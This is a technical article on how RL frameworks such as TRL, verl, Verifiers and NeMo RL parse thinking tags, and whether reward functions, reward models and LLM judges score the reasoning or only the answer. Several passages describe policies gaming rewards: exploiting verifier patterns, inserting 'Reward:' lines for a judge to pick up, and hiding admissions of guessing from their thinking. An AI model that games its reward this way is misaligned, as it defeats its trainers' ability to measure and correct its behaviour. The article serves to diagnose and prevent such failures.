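Verifiers, a library for building RL tasks and their reward functions, has a parser called *ThinkParser* that removes thinking on the training side. It returns the text after the last closing tag. If there is no closing tag, it is designed to return an empty string, so that a rollout that runs out of tokens while thinking gets no credit for a number that happens to appear in its unfinished reasoning.

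The same page warns users not to use ThinkParser with Qwen3 or DeepSeek-R1, because these models "automatically parse think tags". If a server or template has already removed the thinking, the answer has no closing tag, and ThinkParser returns an empty string whether or not the answer is correct. Every rollout in a group then gets the same correctness reward, so under GRPO that reward provides no training signal.

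The warning's wording is misleading, though, because a model doesn't parse its own output. Qwen3 generates the tags like any other tokens, and whether they reach ThinkParser depends on the software in between. If the server has no reasoning parser, Qwen3's text should still contain its closing tag, and ThinkParser should work. On such a server, a user who followed the warning and chose a parser that leaves the text unchanged would have the thinking scored along with the answer. A team should look at an actual message from its own server before choosing a parser.

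In Verifiers, another class, MaybeThinkParser, is recommended for models that may or may not write think tags. Its purpose suggests that it returns the full text when there is no closing tag. If so, it avoids the empty strings but does not protect against truncated rollouts, whose unfinished thinking would count as the answer.

### The missing opening tag

A rollout can lack its opening tag even when the model and the software worked correctly. The Qwen3.5 template, like QwQ's, writes the opening tag at the end of the prompt, so the model's output has only the closing tag. According to vLLM's documentation, Qwen3 models up to the 2507 release generate the opening tag themselves. A team that moves from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 may therefore need to change its parser or its reward functions.

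The table below shows how different methods handle an output that consists of thinking, a closing tag and an answer.

| Method | Result when the opening tag is in the prompt |
|---|---|
| ThinkParser's main function | Returns the answer |
| SmolLM's response schema | Puts the thinking, the closing tag and the answer in `content` |
| Server parser that needs both tags | Leaves the reasoning field empty |
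| Newer vLLM parser for Qwen3.5 | Separates the thinking from the answer |
| Format reward that requires both tags | Gives 0 |

An older edition of vLLM's *qwen3 reasoning parser* describes the parser as extracting the text between the two tags, so upgrading the server may change how it parses the same output. An answer in *GLM 4.7-FP8 Reasoning Start Issues?*, a forum thread about a different model family, gives the same explanation for an empty reasoning field and suggests editing the chat template so that the model writes the opening tag. If the thinking stays in `content` when the reasoning field is empty, a scorer that reads only `content` will score it.

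Failures in format rewards are harder to notice. In Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, `think_format_reward` gives 1 if the reasoning is enclosed in both tags and 0 otherwise. ThinkParser's own format reward is stricter, requiring each assistant message to start with an opening tag, contain exactly one of each tag and have some text after the closing one. In the documentation's example, this reward has a weight of 0.1 and correctness a weight of 1.

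If the prompt already contains the opening tag, every well-formed rollout scores 0 on format. Under GRPO this makes little difference at first, because when every rollout misses the 0.1 format bonus, the group mean also falls by 0.1 and the advantages stay the same. But if one rollout begins with a second opening tag, it alone gets the bonus. In a group where every answer is correct, dividing by the standard deviation turns that 0.1 into a large advantage, and training would then teach the model to repeat the tag.

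A reward function can't easily detect that the tag is in the prompt. TRL passes the prompt to the function as the original list of messages, without the text that the template added. In verl, the manager decodes the prompt for printing but doesn't pass that string to the scoring function. The simplest solution is for the training code to check that the formatted prompt ends with an opening tag and, if it does, add the tag back before scoring.

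TRL used to do something similar when a prompt ended with an unfinished assistant message, which some teams use to start the model's reply. The trainer put the text of that message in front of the completion before scoring. The pull request that introduced parsing removed this step, and qgallouedec noted that there hadn't been time to look into supporting it again. The April 2026 code doesn't have it either. If a team used such a message to supply the opening tag, its scored text would have had both tags before the change and only the closing tag afterwards.

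Truncation is hardest to detect when the opening tag is in the prompt. If the model runs out of tokens before it closes its thinking, the decoded text has no tags and looks like a direct answer. Code that works only from the text can't tell the two apart, but the token IDs can help, because a truncated output doesn't end with an end-of-sequence or padding token. TRL uses this test for its `mask_truncated_completions` option, which excludes truncated rollouts from the weight update but still scores them and includes their rewards in the group's mean and standard deviation. If a scorer treats unfinished thinking as an answer, the reward still affects the advantages of the other rollouts in the group.

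## Rule-based reward functions that read or skip the reasoning

After decoding and parsing, a rule-based reward function receives a string that may or may not contain the thinking. Most of these functions find the answer by looking for a marker, such as a LaTeX box (`\boxed{}`), a row of hash signs or the word "Answer", and compare the marked text with the reference solution. An answer that appears only in the thinking may count, depending on the marker and on how much of the string the function searches.

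### Two accuracy functions in TRL

Hugging Face's *Reward Functions* describes two functions in TRL that check mathematical answers. `accuracy_reward` checks the full completion, while `reasoning_accuracy_reward` removes the reasoning and checks only the text after the last closing think tag. Both use a mathematics library that recognises equivalent expressions.

The documentation gives an example that applies the second function to three outputs for a problem whose answer is 1/3. The first output contains a closed reasoning section followed by a boxed 1/3, and earns 1. The second has the same structure but boxes 1/2, and gets 0. The third boxes 1/3 among some partial answers in its reasoning but stops without a closing tag or a final answer, and also gets 0.

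Hugging Face gives no result for `accuracy_reward` on the third output, but it should be 1, because the function doesn't look for think tags. In its documented example, a boxed answer after a few words of prose gets full reward. The same unfinished rollout therefore gets full reward or none, depending on which of the two similarly named functions the team chose.

According to a third-party copy of the TRL documentation, any completion without a closing tag receives 0 as a penalty for incomplete reasoning. But as with ThinkParser, correct answers also fail if a parser or the decoding step has already removed the tag.

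| What the content field contains | `accuracy_reward` checks | `reasoning_accuracy_reward` checks |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, closing tag, answer | Everything | The answer |
| The answer alone, after parsing | The answer | Nothing, always 0 |
| Thinking and answer, tags dropped | Everything | Nothing, always 0 |
| Unfinished thinking | The thinking | Nothing, always 0 |

Readers therefore can't tell from a function's name in a configuration file whether the reward covered the thinking. In the second row, only the function without "reasoning" in its name works as an answer-only scorer. Users can also replace the closing tag with their own delimiters, which they would need to do for a model such as gpt-oss that doesn't use think tags.

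TRL hasn't always offered both functions. Hugging Face's *Reward Functions* for TRL 0.25.0 lists only `accuracy_reward`, and a later edition shows that both were present by version 1.3.0. When the library couldn't parse a reference solution, the older version compared its text directly with the completion's, so a completion with pages of thinking would almost never match a short reference. The current version returns no reward for such a problem, so the trainer skips it.

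### verl's scorers and code derived from them

verl selects the scoring function by the dataset's name. In *upload_model / __init__.py*, a modified copy of verl's selection code that JackyChunKit uploaded to Hugging Face, problems labeled `openai/gsm8k` go to one function and those labeled `lighteval/MATH` to another. Problems whose dataset name starts with "aime" go to a third, written for DAPO, a training recipe that builds on GRPO. An unknown name stops the run with an error. Relabeling a dataset can therefore change which part of the output earns the reward, without any edit to the scoring code.

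GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems. verl's *Implment [sic] Reward Function for Dataset* says that the model must put its final answer after four hash signs. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one in the right format earns 0.1, and an output without the format earns 0. Oumi, another training framework, states that its GSM8K function derives from verl's, but the function's documented signature sets the credit for format alone to 0 by default.

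XTuner, another open framework, publishes a GSM8K scorer with the same answer format. To save time, the scorer keeps only the last 300 characters of a response, then takes the last number that follows four hash signs. According to a code comment beside the cutoff, 300 characters is a safe stand-in for 300 tokens, but English text averages about four characters per token, so the window is closer to 75 tokens.

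This shortcut works as a rough answer-only filter. If the model writes more than 300 characters after its closing tag, the function never reads the thinking. With a shorter answer, the function also reads the end of the thinking, but this matters only if the answer lacks the hash signs and that part of the thinking contains them. A rollout that hits the token limit while thinking usually gets 0 because it has no hash signs near the cut.

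XTuner's extraction code also has a "flexible" method, off by default, that accepts the last number in the window regardless of what precedes it. With this method, the reward for an unfinished rollout can depend on where the token limit falls. Suppose the question is 3 times 4. If the limit cuts the rollout off just after "3 times 4 is 12", the function finds 12 and gives full reward. If the model goes on to check its work and is cut off after "12 divided by 4 is 3", the function finds 3 and marks the answer wrong.

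For MATH, a collection of competition problems, verl follows the scorer in EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, which takes the last boxed expression in the string and has no 300-character window. Since verl's naive reward manager passes on the whole response, a boxed answer in unfinished thinking counts if no other box follows it. On TRL's third example, this scorer should give 1, as `accuracy_reward` does.

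In *model111 / larm /data /utils /math_utils.py*, an altered copy of the same scorer, someone disabled the line that finds the last box and replaced it with one that finds the first. If a model boxes a draft result while thinking and the scorer receives the whole response, the scorer would check only that draft, and the final answer would not affect the reward.

The naive manager was the default in verl version 0.5. The default is now Reward Loop, which distributes the scoring and supports mixtures of scorers (verl, *Reward Loop*). A recipe that names only its scoring function therefore omits part of how the reward is computed.

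### The DAPO scorer and the cost of a narrow search

NVIDIA adapted verl's DAPO scorer for NeMo RL. The adapted version, in *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier*, also keeps only the last 300 characters, because the longest answer in the MATH-500 benchmark has 159. It takes the rest of the line after the last "Answer:", in upper or lower case. It then drops everything up to the last equals sign and compares the remainder with the reference as text.

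Thinking that ends with the line "answer: 3 × 4 = 12" would therefore earn full reward even if the model never closed its thinking. "The answer is 12" would fail because it has no colon, and "Answer: 12, but let me check" would fail because the function compares the entire rest of the line. An optional strict mode instead looks for a box in the last 100 characters. The normal mode rejects TRL's third example, but strict mode should accept it because the whole output is shorter than 100 characters and contains the right fraction in a box.

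These details can affect scores more than differences between models do. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) compares three ways of scoring identical outputs from Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. The prompt called for a last line beginning with "Answer:", but the model mostly used the `\boxed{}` format it had learned in training.

| Scoring method | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Answer:" in the last 300 characters, compared as text | 18.55% |
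| The same, but accepting a box if there is no "Answer:" | 78.15% |
| Full response, compared as mathematics | 96.35% |

The post attributes the second jump to equivalent forms, such as 0.5 for 1/2, and its examples fit that explanation. But the last method also searches more text, so boxed answers in the thinking may have contributed a little.

These are evaluation results, and nobody trained a model on these scores for the comparison. But if a team used the first method as a reward, most of the model's correct outputs would receive no reward, and the fastest way for the model to raise its reward would be to change its last line. Other results in the same post suggest how large this effect could be. After a different kind of training that made the model more concise, accuracy rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under the first method but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under the third. A reward curve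 from the first method would have looked like a large improvement in mathematical ability.

### When the rollout ends before the closing tag

Python's `split` function returns the whole string when the separator is missing. A scorer that splits at the closing think tag and keeps the last piece therefore reads only the answer when the tag is present, but reads all the thinking when a rollout ends before the tag. In 2025, Ai2's Open Instruct had a helper that worked this way, although not all of its scorers used it. The DeepScaleR scorer in slime, the framework behind Z.ai's GLM models, returned 0 if the tag was missing. rLLM, from the team that made DeepScaleR, gave a separate format-error reward for a missing tag when format rewards were on, and searched the entire response when they were off. All three projects change often, so their current releases may behave differently.

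Verifiers' *MaybeThinkParser* also returns the full text when it finds no think tags. In one documented use, its output goes to a function that extracts boxed answers, so a correct boxed answer in unfinished thinking could earn credit.

Some scorers require the answer to be in its own tags. In NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.rewards*, two functions compare only the text inside answer tags, so a draft in the thinking shouldn't count unless the model puts those tags around it. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, does something similar for MATH. PyTorch documents a default reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong one in valid tags and 0 for anything else. TorchRL's GSM8K scorer, shown in PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.gsm8k*, parses the thinking and the answer together, and a parsing error leaves both empty, so the model can lose its reward over a badly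 formed think block even when the answer is right.

NeMo RL also has `geo3k_reward`, which matches the behaviour of a verl function for geometry problems. The reward is 0.9 times accuracy plus 0.1 times format correctness. A rollout that boxes the right answer but never closes its thinking should get 0.9, losing only the format part. A correctly formatted rollout with a wrong answer gets 0.1, so the format penalty is far too small to offset the reward for a correct answer with unfinished thinking.

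The table applies each scorer's rules to TRL's third example, in which the unfinished thinking contains 1/3 in a box. Only the result for `reasoning_accuracy_reward` comes from published output; the others follow from the code or its description.

| Scorer | What it looks for | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| TRL, `accuracy_reward` | An answer anywhere in the content | 1 |
| TRL, `reasoning_accuracy_reward` | An answer after the last closing tag | 0 |
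| verl, GSM8K | A number after four hash signs | 0 |
| verl, MATH | The last box in the response | 1 |
| NeMo RL, DAPO | "Answer:" in the last 300 characters | 0 |
| NeMo RL, DAPO in strict mode | A box in the last 100 characters | 1 |
| NeMo RL, `geo3k_reward` | A box, plus correct format | 0.9 |
| TorchRL, MATH | An answer in answer tags | 0 |

NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's companion library of training environments, is harder to place in the table. The sample code in NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match* extracts the last boxed answer from the `output_text` field and gives a reward of 0 if there is none. The server's parser determines whether unfinished thinking ends up in that field.

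Truncated rollouts may be common when a model is learning to think at length, and giving them credit changes what the model learns. With `accuracy_reward`, a model that boxes its best guess early can still earn credit if it runs out of tokens, whereas `reasoning_accuracy_reward` gives no credit for that guess unless the model closes its thinking in time and then repeats it.

### Rewards for format, length and repetition

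A team can exclude the thinking from its accuracy reward and still use other rewards that depend on the thinking. Frameworks usually add these to the accuracy reward, each with its own weight.

TRL's `think_format_reward` requires an output to start with the opening think tag, contain only one opening tag, and include the closing tag. The pattern given in the third-party TRL documentation accepts any text between the tags and doesn't require an answer afterwards, so a model could earn this reward with an empty think block. Only the accuracy reward encourages the model to write something useful there. NeMo RL's version also expects answer tags, and the tag names have to match those in the team's prompt file.

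TRL's cosine reward combines correctness with length. With |y| for the number of tokens in the completion and L for the maximum, the formula is:

    reward = v_min + ½ (v_max − v_min) × (1 + cos(π|y| / L))

By default, the reward for a correct answer starts near 1 for very short outputs and falls to 0.5 at the length limit. For wrong answers, the reward rises from −1 to −0.5 as the output gets longer. In Hugging Face's example, the limit is 100 tokens and both outputs have 50, so the cosine is 0 and the reward is 0.75 for the correct output and −0.75 for the wrong one.

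The token count includes the thinking, so this reward favours short reasoning when the model's answer is right and long reasoning when it is wrong. Hugging Face describes the latter as a way to preserve exploration. The reward checks correctness the same way as `accuracy_reward`, so unfinished thinking that contains the correct boxed answer should earn 0.5 at the length limit instead of −0.5. The limit in the formula, L, also needs to match the generation limit, because the cosine as written rises again beyond L. Unless the code caps the length first, a correct output of length 2L would earn the full 1.

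The repetition penalty depends on the actual wording of the thinking. It takes every run of n consecutive tokens in the completion (three by default) and computes:

    penalty = (1 − unique runs / all runs) × maximum penalty

The documentation uses runs of two tokens and a maximum penalty of −1. Four different tokens contain no repeated pair and get 0. Five copies of the same token contain four pairs, only one of them unique, so the penalty is −0.75. The function works on token IDs, so no parser or decoding option can exclude the thinking from its input.

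The repetition penalty is meant to stop a model from filling space with repeated text, but careful reasoning can also be repetitive. Suppose a model writes a calculation of 20 different tokens, then checks it by writing the same 20 again. Of the 38 three-token runs, 18 are repeats, so the penalty is about −0.47. If the model had checked the result in different words, the penalty would have been close to zero. The rest of the text in a long rollout would dilute this effect, but a function that only counts repeated tokens can still train a model to rephrase its reasoning.

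The overlong penalty, which comes from the DAPO paper, applies only near the length limit. L_max is the limit and L_cache is the width of a zone just below it:

    0                                 if |y| ≤ L_max − L_cache
    (L_max − L_cache − |y|) / L_cache  if L_max − L_cache < |y| ≤ L_max
    −1                                if |y| > L_max

If the limit is 100 tokens and the penalty zone covers the last 20, an output of up to 80 tokens gets no penalty, one of 90 gets (100 − 20 − 90) / 20 = −0.5, and one that reaches 100 gets −1. verl's *Recipe* for DAPO uses the same slope, multiplied by an adjustable factor, and adds the resulting penalty to the correctness reward.

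The overlong penalty can cancel the credit for a truncated rollout. If TRL's third example had stopped at the token limit, `accuracy_reward` would give 1 and the penalty −1, for a total of 0 at equal weights. With `reasoning_accuracy_reward`, the total would be −1. Combining the penalty with the more lenient `accuracy_reward` therefore gives unfinished thinking no net reward when it contains the right answer, and a negative reward otherwise.

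DAPO also proposed leaving truncated rollouts out of the weight update. Swift, a training framework from ModelScope, offers this as `overlong_filter`. Its stated reason is that when an output is cut off, training can't easily separate a loss of reward for quality from one for length. verl's recipe doesn't implement the filter, because most of the DAPO experiments, including the best one, ran without it. NeMo RL supports the overlong penalty, and NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.reward_functions* also lists `stop_properly_penalty_coef`, a setting whose name suggests a penalty for outputs that don't end on their own.

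### Why a correctness check puts less pressure on wording

A correctness check that happens to read the thinking still ignores nearly all of it. It extracts one short string and compares that with the reference:

    reward = compare(extract(thinking + answer), reference)

Two rollouts with the same extracted string get the same reward, however much their reasoning differs. When a judge scores quality instead, any sentence it reads can change the score.

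GRPO makes the difference larger. If every rollout in a group is right, a correctness check leaves all the advantages at 0, but small differences between a judge's scores still produce advantages as large as big differences would. As a model improves, more of its groups contain only correct answers, so the check gives no training signal on more questions while the judge continues to rank the reasoning.

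When some answers in a group are wrong, the check affects the thinking mostly as an answer-only check would, by reinforcing whatever came before correct answers. siiRL's *DeepScaleR Example with PPO* presents this as a way to teach a logical, step-by-step process, but it can do that only where such reasoning leads to correct answers more often than guesses or shortcuts do.

A rule-based reward that reads the thinking puts a narrower pressure on the model, affecting where it writes candidate answers and how it marks them. The model might learn to box results early, or to avoid writing "Answer:" before it is sure. These habits hardly affect whether a person can follow the reasoning. If a model writes in its thinking that it plans to guess, a correctness check doesn't lower its reward for saying so, but a judge might, which could teach the model to leave the admission out.

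*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* reports that rule-based verifiers miss correct answers in unfamiliar formats, which mainly pushes a model towards the expected format. It also reports that model-based verifiers wrongly accept certain patterns in a response as correct, and that models in training learn to exploit those patterns to inflate their rewards. This can reward particular phrases, and if the verifier reads the whole response, the model can learn to put them in its thinking.

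## Reward models and LLM judges in open frameworks

A reward model or an LLM judge grades all the text in its input, and each framework builds that input differently. A chat template usually determines what the input to a reward model contains, and a prompt written by the user usually does so for a judge.

### How a reward model turns text into a score

Most reward models are language models whose last layer outputs a single number instead of predicting the next token. As RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, developers train them on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores:

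    Δ = score(chosen) − score(rejected)
    loss = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 between the two scores gives a loss of 0.69, and a gap of 3 gives 0.05. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the loss, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

GRPO also uses only the differences between scores, so visible thinking affects training only when it changes some scores more than others. This happens if the reward model gives higher scores to certain ways of reasoning, or if it receives the thinking for only some rollouts.

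A reward model's score often comes from the hidden state (the model's internal numbers) at the end-of-sequence token. This token comes after the thinking and the answer, so both can affect the score. TRL's trainer uses the last token that isn't padding. With Qwen3's template, that token is a line break, which the template adds after the end-of-turn marker. This is harmless if the reward model's training text ended the same way.

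### How TRL formats the reward model's input

When the prompts are lists of messages, Hugging Face's code joins the prompt and completion messages and formats the result with the reward model's own chat template. It then tokenizes the text without adding special tokens, pads it on the right and uses the classifier's single output as the reward.

The trainer also passes the template options for the policy (the model being trained) to the reward model's template. `enable_thinking` has no effect there, because the reward model's input doesn't open a new reply, but `preserve_thinking` can. On a literal reading of Kimi K2.6's template, a reward model that used it would also receive the thinking if a team turned on `preserve_thinking` for the policy.

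The trainer doesn't pass tool definitions to the reward model, so the model may receive a tool call without a description of what the tool does. The code also sets no maximum length for the reward model's input. If the template keeps the thinking, a rollout with 30,000 thinking tokens goes in whole, even if the reward model was trained only on much shorter text.

When prompts are stored as plain strings, the trainer joins the prompt and completion without applying a template. No step parses out or deletes the thinking, so it is always in the reward model's input. Converting a dataset from messages to strings can therefore change the scoring from answer-only to whole-response. If the strings contain the policy's role markers, a reward model from another family will also receive markers that its developers never used.

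### Two ways to call a reward model in verl

verl's older reward worker has a setting called `input_tokenizer`. If the user leaves it empty, the worker passes the policy's token IDs straight to the reward model, with the prompt, the thinking and the answer all included. If the user names a tokenizer, the worker does the following:

1. It decodes the response with that tokenizer, keeping the special tokens.
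2. It removes the end-of-sequence marker.
3. It puts everything else into the content field of an assistant message.
4. It formats the conversation with the reward model's chat template and tokenizes it again.

Even when the policy and the reward model share a tokenizer and a template, this setting can determine whether the reward depends on the thinking. Leaving it empty makes sense in that case, because the second round of formatting looks redundant and skipping it seems to save a little computation. For two Qwen3 models and a single-turn rollout, the thinking is preserved either way. But if both models use DeepSeek-R1's original template, which appears to delete thinking even from the final message, the reward model receives the thinking with direct token IDs and only the answer with reformatting.

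Truncation can cause the opposite problem. When the formatted text is too long, the older worker by default keeps the beginning and cuts the end. If a team limits the reward model's input to 4,096 tokens and the policy generates 6,000 tokens of thinking, the reward model scores only the question and the first part of the thinking, without the answer. The limit is normally the length of the policy's padded sequences, so this mainly affects teams that set a lower one. A team can check the formatting in the console, where the worker prints the first conversation of each batch it reformats.

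In December 2025, verl's *[doc] feat*, an update to the project's documentation, announced that Reward Loop would eventually replace the older workers, and by February 2026 Reward Loop was the default. According to verl's documentation, it follows the standard practice of passing the question and the rollout to the reward model. The function that prepares this input, `_preprocess_reward_inputs`, appears to put the whole decoded response in an assistant message, as the older worker's reformatting route did. If so, a team that used to pass token IDs directly to an R1-type reward model would no longer have the thinking included in its scoring after upgrading.

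If the configuration names a custom reward function, Reward Loop's worker calls that function instead of scoring the rollout with the reward model. This can surprise users, because adding a small function for a length penalty replaces the reward model's score unless the function also calls the reward model and adds its result. When it does, the function determines what text the reward model receives, so the same model can receive different text depending on which part of verl calls it.

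### Reward models in other frameworks

In its 2025 code, OpenRLHF, another open training framework, passed conversations to the reward model without reformatting them. A reward model in the same training job received the policy's token sequence, and one on a separate server received the decoded text of that sequence, including special tokens. Both inputs contained the thinking, regardless of the reward model's own template. The drawback is that a reward model built on Llama would receive a Qwen3 conversation with Qwen3's role markers.

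NeMo RL's reward model environment, as released in 2025, was closer to TRL in that it formatted the messages with the reward model's tokenizer and template. Swift's default plugin also encodes the messages with the template configured for the reward model.

| Framework and setting | What determines the format | Is the thinking in the input? |
|---|---|---|
| TRL, prompts as messages | Reward model's template | Depends on the template and the message fields |
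| TRL, prompts as strings | Prompt and completion joined | Yes |
| verl, older worker, `input_tokenizer` empty | Policy's token IDs | Yes |
| verl, older worker, `input_tokenizer` set | Reward model's template | Depends on the template |
| verl, Reward Loop | Reward model's template, apparently | Depends on the template |
| OpenRLHF, 2025 | Policy's tokens or decoded text | Yes |
| NeMo RL, 2025 | Reward model's template | Depends on the template |
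| Swift | Template configured for the reward model | Depends on the template |

### One rollout and three reward models

Suppose a team trains a Qwen3 model in TRL and asks it for the capital of Australia. The model writes "Sydney is the largest city, but the capital is Canberra" inside its think tags, then answers "Canberra". The team is choosing between three reward models, whose chat templates come from Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1.

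At first, the tokenizer has no response schema, so the whole output is in the content field. Llama 3.1's template has no rule about thinking and copies the content between its role and end-of-turn markers. The reward model receives the remark about Sydney, the think tags and the answer as one piece of text. Qwen3's template keeps thinking that comes after the last user query, so its reward model also receives everything, in a format that its developers may have used in training. R1's template appears to delete the thinking, so its reward model receives only "Canberra".

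If a response schema moves the thinking into `reasoning_content`, Llama 3.1's template ignores that field, so its reward model receives only the answer. Qwen3's template writes a think block from the field. R1's template copies `content`, which no longer includes any thinking.

| Reward model's template | Thinking in the content field | Thinking in `reasoning_content` |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Thinking and answer | Answer |
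| Qwen3 | Thinking and answer | Thinking and answer |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Answer | Answer |

The new field changes the input only for the Llama-based reward model. This pairing is realistic because verl's documentation uses a Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B as its example of a reward model. TRL adds a schema when a team gives the policy a tool, which could switch such a reward model from scoring the whole response to scoring only the answer, even though nobody had changed it.

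The field name also matters. If the schema calls the field `thinking`, Qwen3's template ignores it, and a reward model using that template receives an empty think block before the answer. Depending on its training data, the reward model might score that answer differently from the same answer with no think block.

If the model hits the token limit before it closes its thinking, and the text is in the content field, all three templates pass the unfinished thinking to the reward model. R1's template therefore passes on the answer when there is one, and reasoning only when the rollout was cut off before the answer.

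Suppose the R1-type reward model gives 2.0 to seven identical answers and 1.5 to one unfinished rollout in a group of eight. The mean is 1.9375 and the standard deviation, as TRL calculates it, is about 0.177. The unfinished rollout gets an advantage of −2.47 and the others get +0.35 each. This is sensible because the unfinished rollout gave no answer.

But if the reward model scores long explanations highly and gives the unfinished text 2.5, the advantages reverse sign. The rollout that never answered gets +2.47, and training makes its thinking more likely. Even a score of 2.05 would give nearly the same advantages.

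### How judges get their input

A judge's input is usually a single user message containing instructions, then the question and the response. Chat templates don't change a rollout pasted into a user message, so the judge receives the thinking unless the framework or the user's code has already removed it.

In verl, users who want a judge have to write their own reward function to build the judge's prompt, send the request and extract a score from the reply. The December 2025 documentation describes a generative reward model without such a function as "not permitted".

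verl's documented example does this for GSM8K. It inserts the question and `solution_str` into a prompt template. `solution_str` is the whole decoded response, so the judge reads the thinking as part of the "solution". A team that copies the example gets whole-response scoring without having chosen it. To score only the answer, the function has to cut the string at the closing tag before filling in the prompt, which works only if decoding has left that tag in place.

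The label "solution" may affect the grade. Reasoning models often try an approach, find a mistake and start again. If the prompt doesn't explain that the text includes a draft, the judge could deduct points for an error the model later corrected. It could also give credit for a right answer in the thinking even though the final answer is wrong.

Swift's example judge plugin also sends the thinking to the judge by default. It labels each message as User, Assistant or System and joins the messages into one text. The judge's instructions are to assess whether the response is accurate, complete and relevant, and to give a score from 0 to 1. They don't mention thinking, so whether it counts as part of the response depends on the judge model. The plugin copies only each message's content field, so if an earlier step has moved the reasoning elsewhere, the judge receives only the answer. The plugin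 leaves out any message whose content field is empty, so the judge may be given a question with no reply to grade.

The judge rubric in Verifiers passes the completion through the environment's parser before filling in the judge prompt. The judge receives all the content of the last message with the basic parser, but only the text after the closing tag with ThinkParser. The choice of parser therefore controls both the rule-based rewards and the judge. If a server has already removed the tags, ThinkParser returns an empty response for the judge to compare with the reference answer.

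In 2025, Open Instruct's judge was closer to answer-only scoring. Its code looked for text inside answer tags, then for text after a closing think tag, and gave the judge the whole output if it found neither. The judge therefore saw only the answer in well-formed rollouts, but it saw unfinished thinking when a rollout was cut off before the thinking ended.

NeMo Gym's judges score responses from a model server that can return the reasoning separately from the message text. If the server's reasoning parser is on and works, a judge that reads the message text scores only the answer. A server setting can therefore change the judge's input without any change to its prompt template.

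| Framework | What the judge reads from a normal rollout | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | Whatever the user's function selects | The function, or a response schema |
| verl, documented example | Thinking and answer | The user's function |
| Swift, example plugin | Thinking and answer | A separate reasoning field |
| Verifiers, basic parser | Thinking and answer | Another parser, or the server |
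| Open Instruct, 2025 | Answer | A missing closing tag |
| NeMo Gym | Usually the answer | The server's reasoning parser |

When the judge is also a reasoning model, the policy's think tags can become the same token IDs that the judge uses for its own thinking, particularly if both models come from the same family. The judge then reads a complete think block inside a user message, which is unusual in ordinary chat data and may cause problems. Replacing the tags with plain headings such as "Draft reasoning" and "Final answer" can avoid this. The headings also make clear which part the judge should grade.

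### When a judge returns no usable score

A judge can misinterpret the format, run out of tokens or fail to respond. The code that handles these failures can put indirect pressure on the thinking, because a longer input gives the judge more to cover and makes failure more likely.

The verl example lets the judge write up to 4,096 tokens, then tries to convert the last paragraph of its reply to an integer. If this fails, the reward is 0. A judge that works through a long chain of thought step by step may reach the token limit before it gives a verdict, and the rollout then gets 0 even if its answer is right. A last paragraph reading "Score: 1" or "0.5" also fails the conversion. If the judge's server leaves the content field empty, the code raises an error because it tries to strip spaces from the missing text before it reaches the part that catches errors.

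Swift's plugin searches the judge's output for "Reward:" followed by a number and takes the first match. If the judge writes "Reward: 0.9" partway through its reasoning and ends with "Reward: 0.2", the plugin records 0.9. It could also pick up a number from the policy's thinking if the judge quotes a line that contains "Reward:" and a number. A policy that learned to write such lines could raise its own score. When the plugin finds no score, the rollout gets 0.

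In TRL, a reward function can return `None` when it has no valid score. By default, the trainer adds up the rewards from all functions and counts `None` as 0. If the judge is the only reward function, a rollout it fails to score gets a total reward of 0, which is included in the group's mean and standard deviation. The trainer logs a warning but continues. If the judge gives 0.8 to seven rollouts and fails on the eighth, the eighth gets an advantage of about −2.47, as if it were far worse than the rest. If the judge fails mostly on long rollouts, this acts as an unintended length penalty.

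TRL's other method of combining rewards, `normalize_then_sum`, handles this better. It normalizes each function's scores within the group, ignoring any that are missing, then sets the missing scores to 0 and adds everything up. Since 0 is the group average after normalization, a missing score no longer ranks at the bottom, and the failed judgment has little effect on which thinking the model learns to write.

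Judge scores can also be noisy. The verl example samples from its judge at a temperature of 0.7, so the same rollout can get different scores on different calls. Swift's plugin averages the scores if the judge returns several replies. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't correct a consistent bias toward a certain style of reasoning.

### How visible thinking can bias a score

A reward model may work nearly as well when its input differs slightly from the input it was built for. In *Missing BOS token in tokenized text*, ZhaofengWu asked why a reward model's tokenizer didn't add the usual beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. RLHFlow, the project that released the model, replied that it had trained the model without the token, so it also removed the token when using the model. It said the token changed the model's accuracy by less than 1%.

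That figure comes from a short forum reply with no published test, and it concerns a single token that carries no meaning. Thinking can add thousands of tokens that read differently from a polished reply, with false starts, rejected answers and remarks about the task. A reward model trained on polished replies might treat a wrong intermediate result as an error in the answer, or a page of careful-sounding checks as a sign of quality. An accuracy test that used only polished replies would not reveal either tendency.

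The exploitable patterns in model-based verifiers described earlier suggest that the second danger is real. A model can put such patterns in its thinking without making the final answer look strange.

A team can measure the bias by scoring the same rollouts twice, once with the thinking and once without. Comparing the two averages isn't enough, as an invented example with three rollouts shows.

| Scoring | Rollout A | Rollout B | Rollout C | Mean |
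|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Whole response, reward model 1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Whole response, reward model 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

For both reward models, visible thinking lowers the mean score by 1. With the first, the gaps between the rollouts stay the same, so the advantages don't change. With the second, the order reverses, and training would favor the rollout that scored lowest without the thinking. The effect on training depends on how the thinking changes the ranking and the gaps within each group.

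A reversed order doesn't prove that the reward model is wrong, because rollout C may contain bad reasoning. To help tell which is the case, the team takes several rollouts with the same answer and changes only the thinking before it. If longer or more confident thinking scores higher without being more accurate, the reward model is responding to style. If inserting a real error lowers the score, the model is responding at least partly to substance.

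Existing logs can help find groups of rollouts worth testing. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.experience.rollouts* lists functions that summarise how much rewards vary within one prompt's rollouts and identify rollouts cut off by the token budget, as well as metrics for a judge's raw scores. If all the answers in a group are equivalent but their rewards differ widely, the scores may depend on the thinking.

### The case for each choice

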